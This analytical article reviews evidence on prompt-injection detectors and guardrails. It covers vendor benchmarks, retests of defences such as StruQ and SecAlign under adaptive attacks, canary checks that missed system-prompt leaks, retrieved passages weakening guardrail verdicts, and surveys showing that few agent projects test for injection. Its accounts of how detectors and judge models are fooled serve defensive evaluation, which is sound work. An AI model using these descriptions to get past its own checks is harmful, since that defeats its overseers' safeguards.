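OpenAI gives more detail about the injection check in its Guardrails library. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reported that the default model caught 98.6% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, on 1,000 synthetic conversations that OpenAI had created. By March 2026, a new version of *Prompt Injection Detection* used a different test, with conversations from the AgentDojo benchmark and 537 synthetic attacks. On this test, the default model caught 0% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, although its AUC was 0.9865, which means that a random attack would score higher than a random harmless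 input about 99% of the time.

The zero is less bad than it looks, because the new test has only 97 harmless conversations and a single false alarm exceeds the 1% limit. At least one harmless conversation evidently scored as high as the most obvious attacks. OpenAI's other figures imply that the default model raises about two false alarms when it catches 95% of attacks, a rate of about 2%. With so few harmless examples, the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 7%.

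NeuralTrust, another security vendor, reported in July 2026 that its jailbreak detector caught 92% of attacks and flagged 2.3% of harmless inputs. This is the most useful of the four claims because both rates come from the same large test. NeuralTrust tested its separate detector for indirect injection on held-out portions of its own training data, which are usually easier for a detector than attacks from a new source.

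| Vendor | Headline figure | Test data | False-alarm rate | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Up to 88% of harmful content blocked | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lakera | PINT score of 97.7% | Lakera's private set of 3,007 inputs | 0.16%, source not stated | No, fixed inputs |
| OpenAI, default model | AUC of 0.9865 | AgentDojo and OpenAI's synthetic attacks | About 2% when it catches 95% of attacks | No, fixed attacks |
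| NeuralTrust | 92% of jailbreak attempts caught | 21,600 inputs in nine languages, half of them attacks | 2.3% | No, fixed inputs |

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless inputs, which is roughly what OpenAI's figures imply for its default model. Suppose also that an application receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks.

- true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95
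- false alarms = 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998
- share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

This share is called precision, and it depends heavily on how common attacks are. If half the inputs were attacks, as in many tests, the same detector would have a precision of about 98%. NeuralTrust reports 97.6% precision on such a test, but in the traffic above, only about 4% of its detector's alarms would be real.

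A much lower false-alarm rate would help. With Lakera's advertised rate of 0.16% and the same 95% detection rate, there would be about 160 false alarms, and 37% of all alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%.

How much 1,998 false alarms matter depends on what the application does with flagged messages. If the kettle shop only logs them, staff can review a sample. If it blocks them, it turns away about 21 harmless requests for each attack it stops.

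### What a run of successes proves

A demonstration usually has far too few trials to support a success rate. Suppose a guardrail fails on a share *q* of attacks, and each trial is independent. The chance that it stops *n* attacks in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect run, known as the 95% upper bound:

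*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attacks stopped, with no failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | about 14% |
| 300 | about 1% |

OpenAI's homework sample tries one forbidden request. If the check blocks it, the developer learns that the check can work, but almost nothing about how often it will. When a check succeeds in all *n* trials and *n* is large, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3 ÷ *n*. A team would therefore need about 3,000 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.1%.

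Even then, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to an attacker who adapts.

### Vendors' rankings of one another

Vendors also publish comparisons with their competitors. Lakera (2024) put its own product first in the PINT results with 98.1%. Microsoft's Azure scored 84.3%, and AWS's guardrails, added later, scored 92.8%. GuardionAI, another vendor, leads its own leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, where AWS catches 5.7% of attacks and Azure 27.9%. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* also ranks the company's own jailbreak detector first.

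A vendor can win its own ranking without cheating, because it will naturally train its product on the attacks it considers important and then test for the same ones. The results also depend on the threshold at which each product flags an input. GuardionAI's product caught 84.6% of attacks but flagged 16.3% of harmless inputs, while AWS's flagged 0.3%. In the traffic example, those rates would produce about 16,000 false alarms for GuardionAI and about 300 for AWS. AWS's product might have caught many more attacks at a more sensitive setting.

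Lakera says in *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* that developers have tuned detectors so closely to the public datasets that 99% accuracy on one of them doesn't mean a detector is effective in practice.

Some vendors test their models on outside data. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports scores of 85% and 86% for IBM's best models on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from researchers at the European Commission. Using an outside benchmark makes it harder for IBM to choose a flattering test, although the company still decides which results to publicise.

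Artificial Analysis, which compared guardrail models in partnership with NVIDIA, says there is no common standard for evaluating them. Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, compares two scores in its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* listings only if they come from the same version of a dataset, with the same labels, metric, threshold policy and testing software. Under that rule, the four vendors' headline figures can't be compared with one another.

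### Retests of published defences

Academic claims have some of the same problems. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, reviewed how researchers had tested recent defences and then tested several more thoroughly. Some of the original studies relied mainly on a single injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. Others did not try adaptive attacks, or judged a detector only by its AUC.

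Two of the defences, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions inside data. Their developers had reported that hand-written attacks almost never worked, and that attacks refined by an automated search succeeded at most 4% of the time. Jia and colleagues paired many user tasks with many injected tasks, and scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model performed the attacker's task. In the table, the first number in each cell is for seven language tasks, such as spam detection, and the second is for multiple-choice questions.

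| Model | Hand-written attack | Automated search | Search adapted to the defence | Score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no defence | 0.52, 0.46 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.65, 0.45 |
| With StruQ | 0.03, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.88 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.54, 0.35 |
| With SecAlign | 0.06, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.72 | 0.46, 0.88 | 0.48, 0.34 |

Both defences helped a lot against the hand-written attack. SecAlign held up partly against the automated search, but StruQ gave no protection against a search adapted to it. These searches need access to a model's internal workings, which an outsider attacking a chatbot built on a closed model wouldn't normally have. They also need so much computing that Jia and colleagues ran them on only 50 and 25 pairs of tasks.

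The defended models were noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. The original studies missed this because they checked only whether the defended and undefended models beat an older model about equally often. Two models can beat a weak model equally often even when one is considerably worse than the other.

Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by their source. The hand-written attack still scored 0.68 and 0.75 against it, so the training had not solved the problem. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and OpenAI has since developed this training further.

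A detector with a high AUC can still make many errors at the threshold it uses. Meta's PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the language tasks and caught every attack, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless inputs. Attention Tracker, which looks for signs inside the model that it is following an injected instruction, had an AUC of 1.00 on both sets. It raised no false alarms but missed 69% of attacks on the multiple-choice questions. An AUC of 1.00 means some threshold would have separated the attacks from the harmless inputs almost perfectly, but the detector used a different one. Once the researchers adapted their attacks to Attention Tracker, it missed at least 66% of them on the language tasks and all of them on the multiple-choice questions.

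Meta's PromptGuard scores 90.4% on PINT, which is hard to reconcile with a false-alarm rate of 89%. The discrepancy may arise partly because Lakera counted only the detector's jailbreak verdicts, not those on indirect injection.

### Three detectors as developers install them

A developer is more likely to install a ready-made detector than to retrain a model. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) tested three such detectors, the open-source packages LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff. The test used 1,000 harmless prompts and 11,000 prompts that had made a test chatbot running GPT-3.5 reveal its system prompt.

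| Package | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with the researchers' repairs | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% |

All three packages helped, but with very different drawbacks. In the traffic example, LLM Guard would catch essentially all 100 attacks but raise about 12,700 false alarms. Vigil would miss about 16 attacks. It raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be up to 0.3%, or about 300 false alarms in the same traffic.

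#### Checks that didn't work

Vigil and Rebuff both include a canary check, which adds a random string to the system prompt and searches each reply for it. If the string appears, the system prompt has probably leaked.

As supplied, Vigil's canary check caught none of the 11,000 attacks, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of any attack type. The model revealed its instructions but left out the canary string, apparently because it didn't treat the string as part of them. After Gakh and Bahsi added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model when to include the string, Rebuff's check caught 41% to 94% of attacks, depending on the type. A developer who installed the original version and never saw a canary alert might have concluded that nobody had extracted the system prompt.

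Rebuff also asks a second model to rate each message with a number. Some attacks made that model reply with text instead, which caused an error in Rebuff's code. Gakh and Bahsi counted these cases as detected attacks, as if Rebuff were designed to block a message when an error occurs. Rebuff's 98.1% therefore describes a repaired package rather than the one developers could install. They also found that an attacker could manipulate the second model into rating an attack as harmless, even when that model was GPT-4o. Both Rebuff and Vigil were early, unfinished releases at the time.

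#### The same classifier at different settings

LLM Guard and Vigil use the same classifier, but LLM Guard fixes the threshold at 0.92 while Vigil lets the developer choose. With the threshold at 0.999, the classifier in Vigil caught 96.8% of attacks and flagged only 1.4% of harmless prompts. That is about 90% fewer false alarms than LLM Guard raised, with a detection rate about three percentage points lower. Gakh and Bahsi picked this threshold using the same prompts they report results on, so the classifier would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

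The same attacks also worked less often on newer models. Without a detector, about 2% worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison favours the newer models, because Gakh and Bahsi kept only prompts that worked on GPT-3.5.

Palit and Woods (2025) tried to compare more of the market, but could test only seven of the 13 tools they identified because some owners of proprietary tools did not take part. Those seven may be better than the rest, since vendors who expect a poor result have a reason to decline. Lakera Guard and LLM Guard did best overall. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they used as a baseline detector, raised too many false alarms to be useful. It had the same problem when Gakh and Bahsi used it as Rebuff's second model, flagging about half of the harmless prompts.

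### When the input is more than a short message

Most detectors are trained on short messages, but an application may send them long documents, emails or tool calls. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when an application retrieves documents and adds them to a user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The study tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two open OpenAI models instructed to act as guardrails.

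The researchers took 6,795 harmful questions and had each guardrail judge them twice, once alone and once with five harmless passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across guardrails. In 72% of the changed cases, the guardrail had correctly flagged the question when it was alone but let it through with the passages. When the guardrails judged models' answers instead, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

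A single passage was enough to cause most of the changed verdicts, and even random passages changed some. For 1,569 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, about two-thirds of the changes corrected a wrong verdict. The passages seem to make guardrails more lenient in general, which helps both innocent users and attackers.

Neither remedy the researchers tried solved the problem. More reasoning reduced the rate of changed verdicts by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in the one model they could test. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents made all five more consistent when they judged answers. But when they judged questions, a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse in four of the five.

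A developer can avoid part of this problem by screening the customer's message before adding retrieved text, such as the kettle shop's returns policy. The retrieved text still needs a separate check if an outsider could have written it.

#### Emails, tables and tool calls

In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested ten prompt-injection detectors on attacks hidden in emails and tables. The harmless examples were 11,248 ordinary prompts from another dataset.

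| Detector | Attacks caught in emails | Attacks caught in tables | Precision, emails | Precision, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | 79% | 88% |
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | 64% | 78% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | 93% | 35% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | 98% | 96% |

PIGuard was the only detector that Mozilla.ai considered good on both sets, and it caught nearly all the attacks. The published precision implies that it also flagged about 26% of the harmless prompts, although Mozilla.ai says it lets them through. Its precision was higher for tables only because that set had twice as many attacks; the false-alarm rate was nearly the same. The harmless examples weren't emails or tables, so the rate for a shop's normal correspondence could be quite different.

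A detector can do very badly on an unfamiliar format. Sentinel missed 98% of the attacks in tables, and a developer who had tested it only on emails would have had no reason to expect that. Mozilla.ai notes that a new version of Sentinel came out after the tests.

Mozilla.ai also tested whether two general-purpose judging models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, could reliably tell if an agent had called the right tool with the right information, and neither could. In three runs on the same data, FlowJudge's verdicts had an agreement score of only about 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It gave one correct call a full score in one run and a lower score in the other two, with self-contradictory explanations. Neither model was built for this task, but a developer might well choose one to approve refund calls because both accept any written criteria.

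### An output filter that recorded no leaks

Ordinary code did better in an April 2026 study by Deep and colleagues at the company Swept AI. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt and had an automated attacker revise its attacks over up to 500 rounds of ten. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers scored each leak out of 1, giving 0.3 for each secret, and considered a defence broken at 0.9.

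| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Input screening with fixed patterns and a second model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Not broken in 500 |
| All of these together | Not broken in 500 |

Short tests were misleading. With the rules at both ends of the prompt, the worst leak after 25 rounds scored 0.05, but by round 277 one had scored 0.95. The ranking of the defences that broke is less certain, since it seems to be based on one long run for each.

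The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran it three more times alone and three times with the other defences, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attacks weren't independent trials, because the attacker built each round on the previous ones. Counting each of the six runs as a single trial puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 39%, compared with 0.02% if every attack had been independent.

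The test design also partly guarantees this result. The filter and the scoring program both look for exact text from the system prompt, so the filter should already have blocked any reply that the program would count as a leak. Both could have missed a reply that paraphrased the instructions or encoded a secret. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this, and Gakh and Bahsi raise the same problem with output checks in general. The zero is still good evidence that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, which is valuable because an exact copy of a password is the easiest kind for a thief to use.

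Deep and colleagues don't report how often the filter blocks harmless replies. If the shop puts its returns policy in the system prompt, a strict version of the filter might stop the bot from quoting that policy to a customer. A filter that searches only for the secrets would avoid this.

When the researchers removed the output filter from the full stack, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but none scored above 0.10. A complete secret scores 0.3, so the scoring program found none in any reply. Each of the other defences, used alone, had failed in fewer than 3,000 attacks, which supports the argument for layering defences.

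Deep and colleagues' recommendations go further than their evidence. They advise companies to restrict sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until "tools like Swept AI" have verified the systems' defences. The experiment compared defences, not verification tools, so it doesn't support choosing the company's own product. Their advice to keep secrets out of prompts is better supported, and developers can follow it without buying anything. But it wouldn't protect the shop's refunds, because a fraudulent refund need not contain any secret text.

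## How often teams test their safeguards

Most open-source agent projects have safeguards, but very few have tests that try a prompt injection. In September 2026 Dai and colleagues reported finding such tests in only 8 of 157 projects. Companies may run more of them in private, though interviews suggest many also do little systematic testing.

### What the 157 projects contain

Dai and colleagues built their sample by searching GitHub for phrases such as "AI agent", "coding agent" and "browser agent", then adding projects from curated lists and related repositories. The searches returned 5,852 results, from which the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable projects. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026, came as a runnable program or package, and let a language model take some action, such as running a command or editing a file. Almost half of the 157 projects in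 the final sample are coding tools. Only 14 serve a specific field, so the results may not apply well to something like the kettle shop's refund bot.

Reviewers then recorded four things about each project: where the agent can act, which controls limit it, which tests exist, and how untrusted text or a model's decision could reach something sensitive. They had to support every label with something visible in the repository. Language models helped find and summarise candidate files, which people checked. The reviewers discussed doubtful cases but didn't measure how often two of them would independently choose the same label, so small differences between the counts mean little.

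Safeguards were common. In 148 projects, a model could run commands on the host computer, and 137 of these (93%) had approval or authorization controls. The share was also above 90% for projects with plugins, browser sessions, outside network access or overlapping routes to the same powers. Fewer of the projects that could run commands had sandboxes (70%). Of the 155 projects that risked leaking passwords or keys, 64% had a way to manage or hide them.

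The approval category, which covers 93% of these projects, is broad. It includes a person confirming a command, but also ordinary access checks, such as the token that the desktop app Cherry Studio requires for its local interface. The share of projects that ask a person before doing something dangerous may therefore be lower than 93%.

Tests became much rarer as they got closer to an actual attack:

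| Kind of test | Projects | What a test might check |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 137 (87.3%) | The program reads a tool's arguments correctly |
| Security or safety | 95 (60.5%) | A browser agent can't open a forbidden site |
| Evaluation or red-team-like | 78 (49.7%) | The agent chooses the right tools over several steps |
| Prompt injection or adversarial | 8 (5.1%) | Hostile text can't steer the agent away from the user's request |

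A project can appear in several rows. The evaluation category includes benchmarks, ordinary task tests and simulated attacks. For example, Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has evaluations that check whether it plans its work and delegates subtasks properly. A project with only such tests would count among the 78 even if nobody had ever tested its agent against an attack. In the shop, a test that the bot looks up an order before refunding it would belong in the evaluation category, while a test with a hostile courier's report would belong in the last category.

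Even some tests in the last category may not involve a model. One of the researchers' examples is oh-my-claudecode, an add-on for Claude Code. Its tests check that the program puts a fixed header before other text and rejects file paths that contain line breaks or lead outside the permitted folder. These are sensible tests of ordinary code, but they don't show whether a model would obey a hostile file, so fewer than eight projects may test this.

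Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which an untrusted page, file or message could influence a later action. Of these, 39 had approval or authorization controls. The researchers report that 97.8% of affected projects had no adversarial tests, which would be 44 of the 45.

Browser Use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser, is one of the projects without an injection test. Its tests do check that forbidden domains stay blocked, that a misleading web address can't get around the block, and that password fields don't reach the model. These tests may be more useful than a few injection attempts, because they check limits that hold even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. A missing injection test is a gap, but it doesn't prove that a project is unsafe.

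### Whether the tests would notice a fault

Dai and colleagues recorded whether tests and safeguards were present, but not whether they worked. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the quality of the tests in ten widely used agents, including Browser Use.

The researchers first measured coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests. They then used mutation testing, in which a tool makes a small change to the program, such as reversing a condition, and reruns the tests. If every test still passes, the tests have missed the fault. OpenAI's reversed homework check is the sort of error mutation testing imitates.

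The analysis focused on code that depends on a model's output, such as code that decides whether to carry out a requested refund. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and caught 34% of the inserted faults. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but the tests still passed.

The number of tests in a project was a poor predictor of the share of faults they caught. The 2,646 tests in OpenHands, a coding agent, caught 42% of the faults, while Kimi Code's 595 tests caught 71%. The tests in RD-Agent, a research agent, caught only 4%. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's result to reusable test tools, including fake models and local servers, which let its developers set up realistic situations without rebuilding them each time.

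Xiong and colleagues also took a random sample of 700 points at which the code makes a decision based on model output. Tests had tried every outcome at only 26% of them, and none at half. Some kinds of decision did better than others:

| Kind of decision | Points where tests tried every outcome |
|---|---|
| Allowing or blocking something under a policy | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Handling a request to use a tool | 63 of 165 (38%) |
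| Responding to the results of an action | 16 of 87 (18%) |
| Recovering from an error | 9 of 51 (18%) |
| Coordinating agents and their work | 14 of 98 (14%) |

Policy decisions, which overlap with the other rows, are the closest to guardrails. They had the best coverage of any kind, but half still had an outcome that no test had tried. Their coverage may be better because they are easy to test: a developer can replace the policy with a fake that always returns "block" and confirm that the application stops. For the shop, this test would show that a refund stops when the checker reports an attack, but not whether the checker can detect one.

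The low figures for error handling and coordination also matter for guardrails. Error handling determines what happens if a checking model crashes or returns nothing. In that case, OpenAI's TypeScript sample let the request through. Coordination matters because a guardrail can stop applying when one agent passes work to another, as in OpenAI's kit.

Xiong and colleagues built a tool, HarnessTester, that uses a language model to write the missing tests. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper was submitted. Not all of the 122 bugs concern safeguards. All ten agents had at least 10,000 stars and tests that the researchers could run, so less popular projects may well be worse.

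### Teams with agents in production

Public repositories leave out most commercial systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers such systems, using interviews with the teams behind 20 agents (14 in full production and six in pilot use) and 306 responses to an online survey, 86 of which concerned systems in production or pilot use. The interviews and survey took place between April and November 2025, so some of these teams may test more now.

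Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agent without a benchmark set, a fixed collection of tasks with expected results. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring of the live system, and A/B tests, in which the team compares outcomes between users given different versions. Of the other five teams, one wrote its benchmark set from scratch with experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material, such as logs and support tickets.

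These figures cover evaluation in general, not just safeguards. A team may test its refund limit without having a benchmark set, or have hundreds of sample questions and never have tried a prompt injection. The 75% is also imprecise. With only 20 teams, the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 91% even if the sample were random, and the researchers recruited the teams through professional contacts and technical events.

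The teams gave practical reasons for not having benchmark sets. Regulated fields such as insurance had little public data, and experts could spend months collecting and labelling examples. A company that builds communication agents said each client had its own tools and local style of conversation, so no single set of tasks would suit them all. Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. An AI insurance agent's mistake may not become apparent until the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Coding agents are easier to evaluate because their developers can compile the code and run its tests.

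Only 31 people answered the survey question on evaluation methods, and they could choose several. People checked the agent's output in 74% of their systems, another model judged it in 52%, and fixed rules did so in 42%. Human checking can be a good safeguard, since an employee who reviews every refund can stop a fraudulent one. But it doesn't measure how well the automatic guardrails work unless the team records which problems the reviewer caught that the guardrails had missed.

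The interviewed teams said they put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security, and they relied mainly on restricting the agent to keep it secure. Six teams gave it read-only access, and three ran it in a sandbox or simulated environment. Restrictions can reasonably replace some tests, because an agent that can't issue refunds can't be tricked into issuing one. But a read-only agent can still leak what it reads, and 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. The restrictions also need testing because they can have holes, as Anthropic's read-only Postgres server did.

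#### A survey from a company that sells evaluation tools

In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 52.4% of organisations reported running offline evaluations, which test an agent on prepared examples instead of live requests. LangChain sells tools for building and evaluating agents. According to *AI Agent Development Status and Trend Summary* (2025), its public survey ran in November and December 2025 and received 1,340 valid responses, mostly from people who already used or followed its products. These respondents probably know more about evaluating agents than most developers do, so the industry-wide figure is likely lower.

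LangChain's percentage is more than twice the share of teams with a benchmark set in Pan and colleagues' interviews, but the two aren't directly comparable. The LangChain survey question wasn't specifically about safeguards, and a respondent who had tried ten sample questions could truthfully answer that the organisation runs offline evaluations.

LangChain found that far more organisations (89%) could observe what their agents were doing, for example by recording their steps and tool calls. These records help teams investigate a known failure, but are less useful for finding an injection that nobody has noticed.

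#### Judging by feel

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). Twelve started with informal "vibe checks", trying out a product and judging whether its responses seemed right. Thirteen used some form of automated test, and 15 consulted experts, a few of whom looked for ways to make the system fail. One participant said that some teams launch without any evaluation.

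Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary response to the unpredictability of language models, and want researchers to help teams make them more systematic. Their argument makes sense for qualities such as humour or a patronising tone, which formal measures often miss. It is less convincing for guardrails, because whether the shop's bot paid a fraudulent refund is a question of fact, and a few attacks tried by hand can't establish how often it would pay one.

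Collecting results didn't necessarily lead to improvements. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble deciding what to do with their results, often because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the model or the retrieved documents had caused a problem. One said colleagues gave no answer when asked whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly. Another said that when an evaluation found problems late in development, the team released the product anyway and put off fixing them.

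Large companies have similar difficulties. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and manual work took up 76.6% of the testing effort.

### What security staff recommend and what they use

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All had used language models and worked in security operations centres, which watch for cyberattacks and respond to them.

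In almost every interview, participants suggested using RAG, which retrieves relevant documents, to reduce false statements. Only one said they used it. Participants also recommended fine-tuning, or further training a model on specialised data, but none had done it. Some said they lacked the data, money or expertise.

Almost all of the 25 people thought that running models on their own servers would easily prevent data leaks, yet 19 used commercial cloud models at work. The two can be consistent if they kept sensitive data out of the cloud. But one security chief described employees who got around the organisation's safeguards by forwarding data to private email accounts so that they could paste it into ChatGPT.

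Human review was much more common. Most participants stressed checking a model's output before acting on it and described this as normal practice, though a few admitted that they didn't always do it. One manager expected that because the tool works well, people would skip one review, then another, until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. Participants also suggested automated validation to guard against excessive trust, but didn't describe having it in place.

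These interviews are only indirect evidence about guardrails in applications. Participants mostly discussed how their own staff should use language models, and several of the safeguards were meant to prevent false statements, not attacks. The researchers also relied on participants' own accounts, and some may have exaggerated how carefully they checked a model's work. If so, the gap between advice and practice is larger than the interviews suggest.

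Many participants also felt they had to adopt language models to keep up with competitors and attackers. Thurner and colleagues worry that organisations will do so before they have adequate safeguards. They also question which recommended safeguards would meaningfully protect organisations in practice. If almost nobody uses a measure, there is little experience to show whether it works, even when almost everyone recommends it.

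### Why so few safeguards have tests

The missing tests have at least five plausible explanations: cost, disagreement about what to test, changing models, tutorials that stop too early, and tests that companies keep private. Several probably apply at once, but the evidence limits how much some of them can explain.

#### Cost

The most directly supported explanation is the effort and expense of evaluation, because practitioners cited it themselves. Pan and colleagues describe months of expert labelling, and practitioners told van der Maden and colleagues that specialists were expensive to recruit and that staff found evaluation boring.

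This can explain why a team has no large benchmark set, but it is a less convincing reason for skipping small tests. The shop's developers could write one hostile courier report and check whether the bot issues a refund. Even that one test could reveal a guardrail that didn't work at all. At least 87 of the 157 open-source projects had security tests but no injection tests, so their developers were willing to spend some time on security. Microsoft's difficulties suggest that a large budget isn't enough.

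#### No agreed threat or passing score

To test a safeguard, a team needs an attack to try and a definition of success. Thirteen participants in van der Maden and colleagues' study had difficulty defining what to measure or what counted as good. One had found plenty of academic evaluation frameworks, but none that anyone had tested in a product. Developers who follow Anthropic's advice to test for prompt injections also have to decide for themselves what to measure and what counts as good.

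The pattern in public code fits this explanation. Tests are more common for forbidden domains and tool requests, where the expected result is clear, than for free text, which can vary endlessly. Xiong and colleagues found that tests had tried every outcome for 43% of decisions about the contents of tool requests, but for only 18% of those about text a model had generated. However, open-ended tests take more work, so the same pattern would appear if effort were the real obstacle, and these studies can't show which explanation is right.

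Ignorance of the threat is a weaker explanation, at least for people who follow security guidance, because OWASP's practitioners ranked prompt injection as the top risk.

#### Models that change

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a test may pass on one run and fail on the next. A participant in a study by van der Maden and colleagues described a model that worked "two times in five". Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because switching to new versions would break their prompts and tests.

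Developers have good reason to repeat a test many times and report a rate, which makes testing slower and more expensive. But this can't explain the gaps that Xiong and colleagues found. The tests for all ten agents relied heavily on fake models, which return whatever the developer specifies, yet they missed most of the inserted faults. Developers can test whether a refund limit holds, or whether the application stops when a checker crashes, without calling a real model.

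#### Tests kept in private

Attackers could study published attack tests, so companies have good reason to keep theirs private, as Lakera does with its benchmark. The 5.1% figure is therefore better treated as the share of projects with visible injection tests, and the share that test for injection may be higher.

Still, 87% of the projects published conventional tests and 60% published security tests, so developers who had injection tests would have to be withholding those in particular. Pan and colleagues reached private teams and found that most had no benchmark set and that security came second to quality. This suggests that the shortage of tests isn't just a result of looking at public code. But they didn't report how many teams tested for injection, so the number of private tests missing from the public count is unknown.

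#### Tutorials that stop too early

Many guardrail lessons end once the sample code blocks a forbidden request, so a developer may reasonably think the work is finished. Injection tests may be rare because developers learned from such lessons, or because they read a thorough lesson and then ran out of time.

None of these studies traced a project's tests, or the lack of them, to anything its developers had read. The interviews with product teams and security staff also don't show how many people learned their methods from tutorials. The current evidence is less able to assess this explanation than any of the others.

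Researchers could test whether tutorials affect how often teams test their safeguards by giving similar groups of developers three versions of the same guardrail tutorial. The first would end after the demonstration, the second would also explain how to test the guardrail, and the third would add a ready-made set of attacks and harmless requests. If the explanation alone led to more testing, the lack of instruction would be part of the reason teams don't test. If only the ready-made set did, the effort of writing tests would matter more. If neither made a difference, researchers would need to look at deadlines and priorities.
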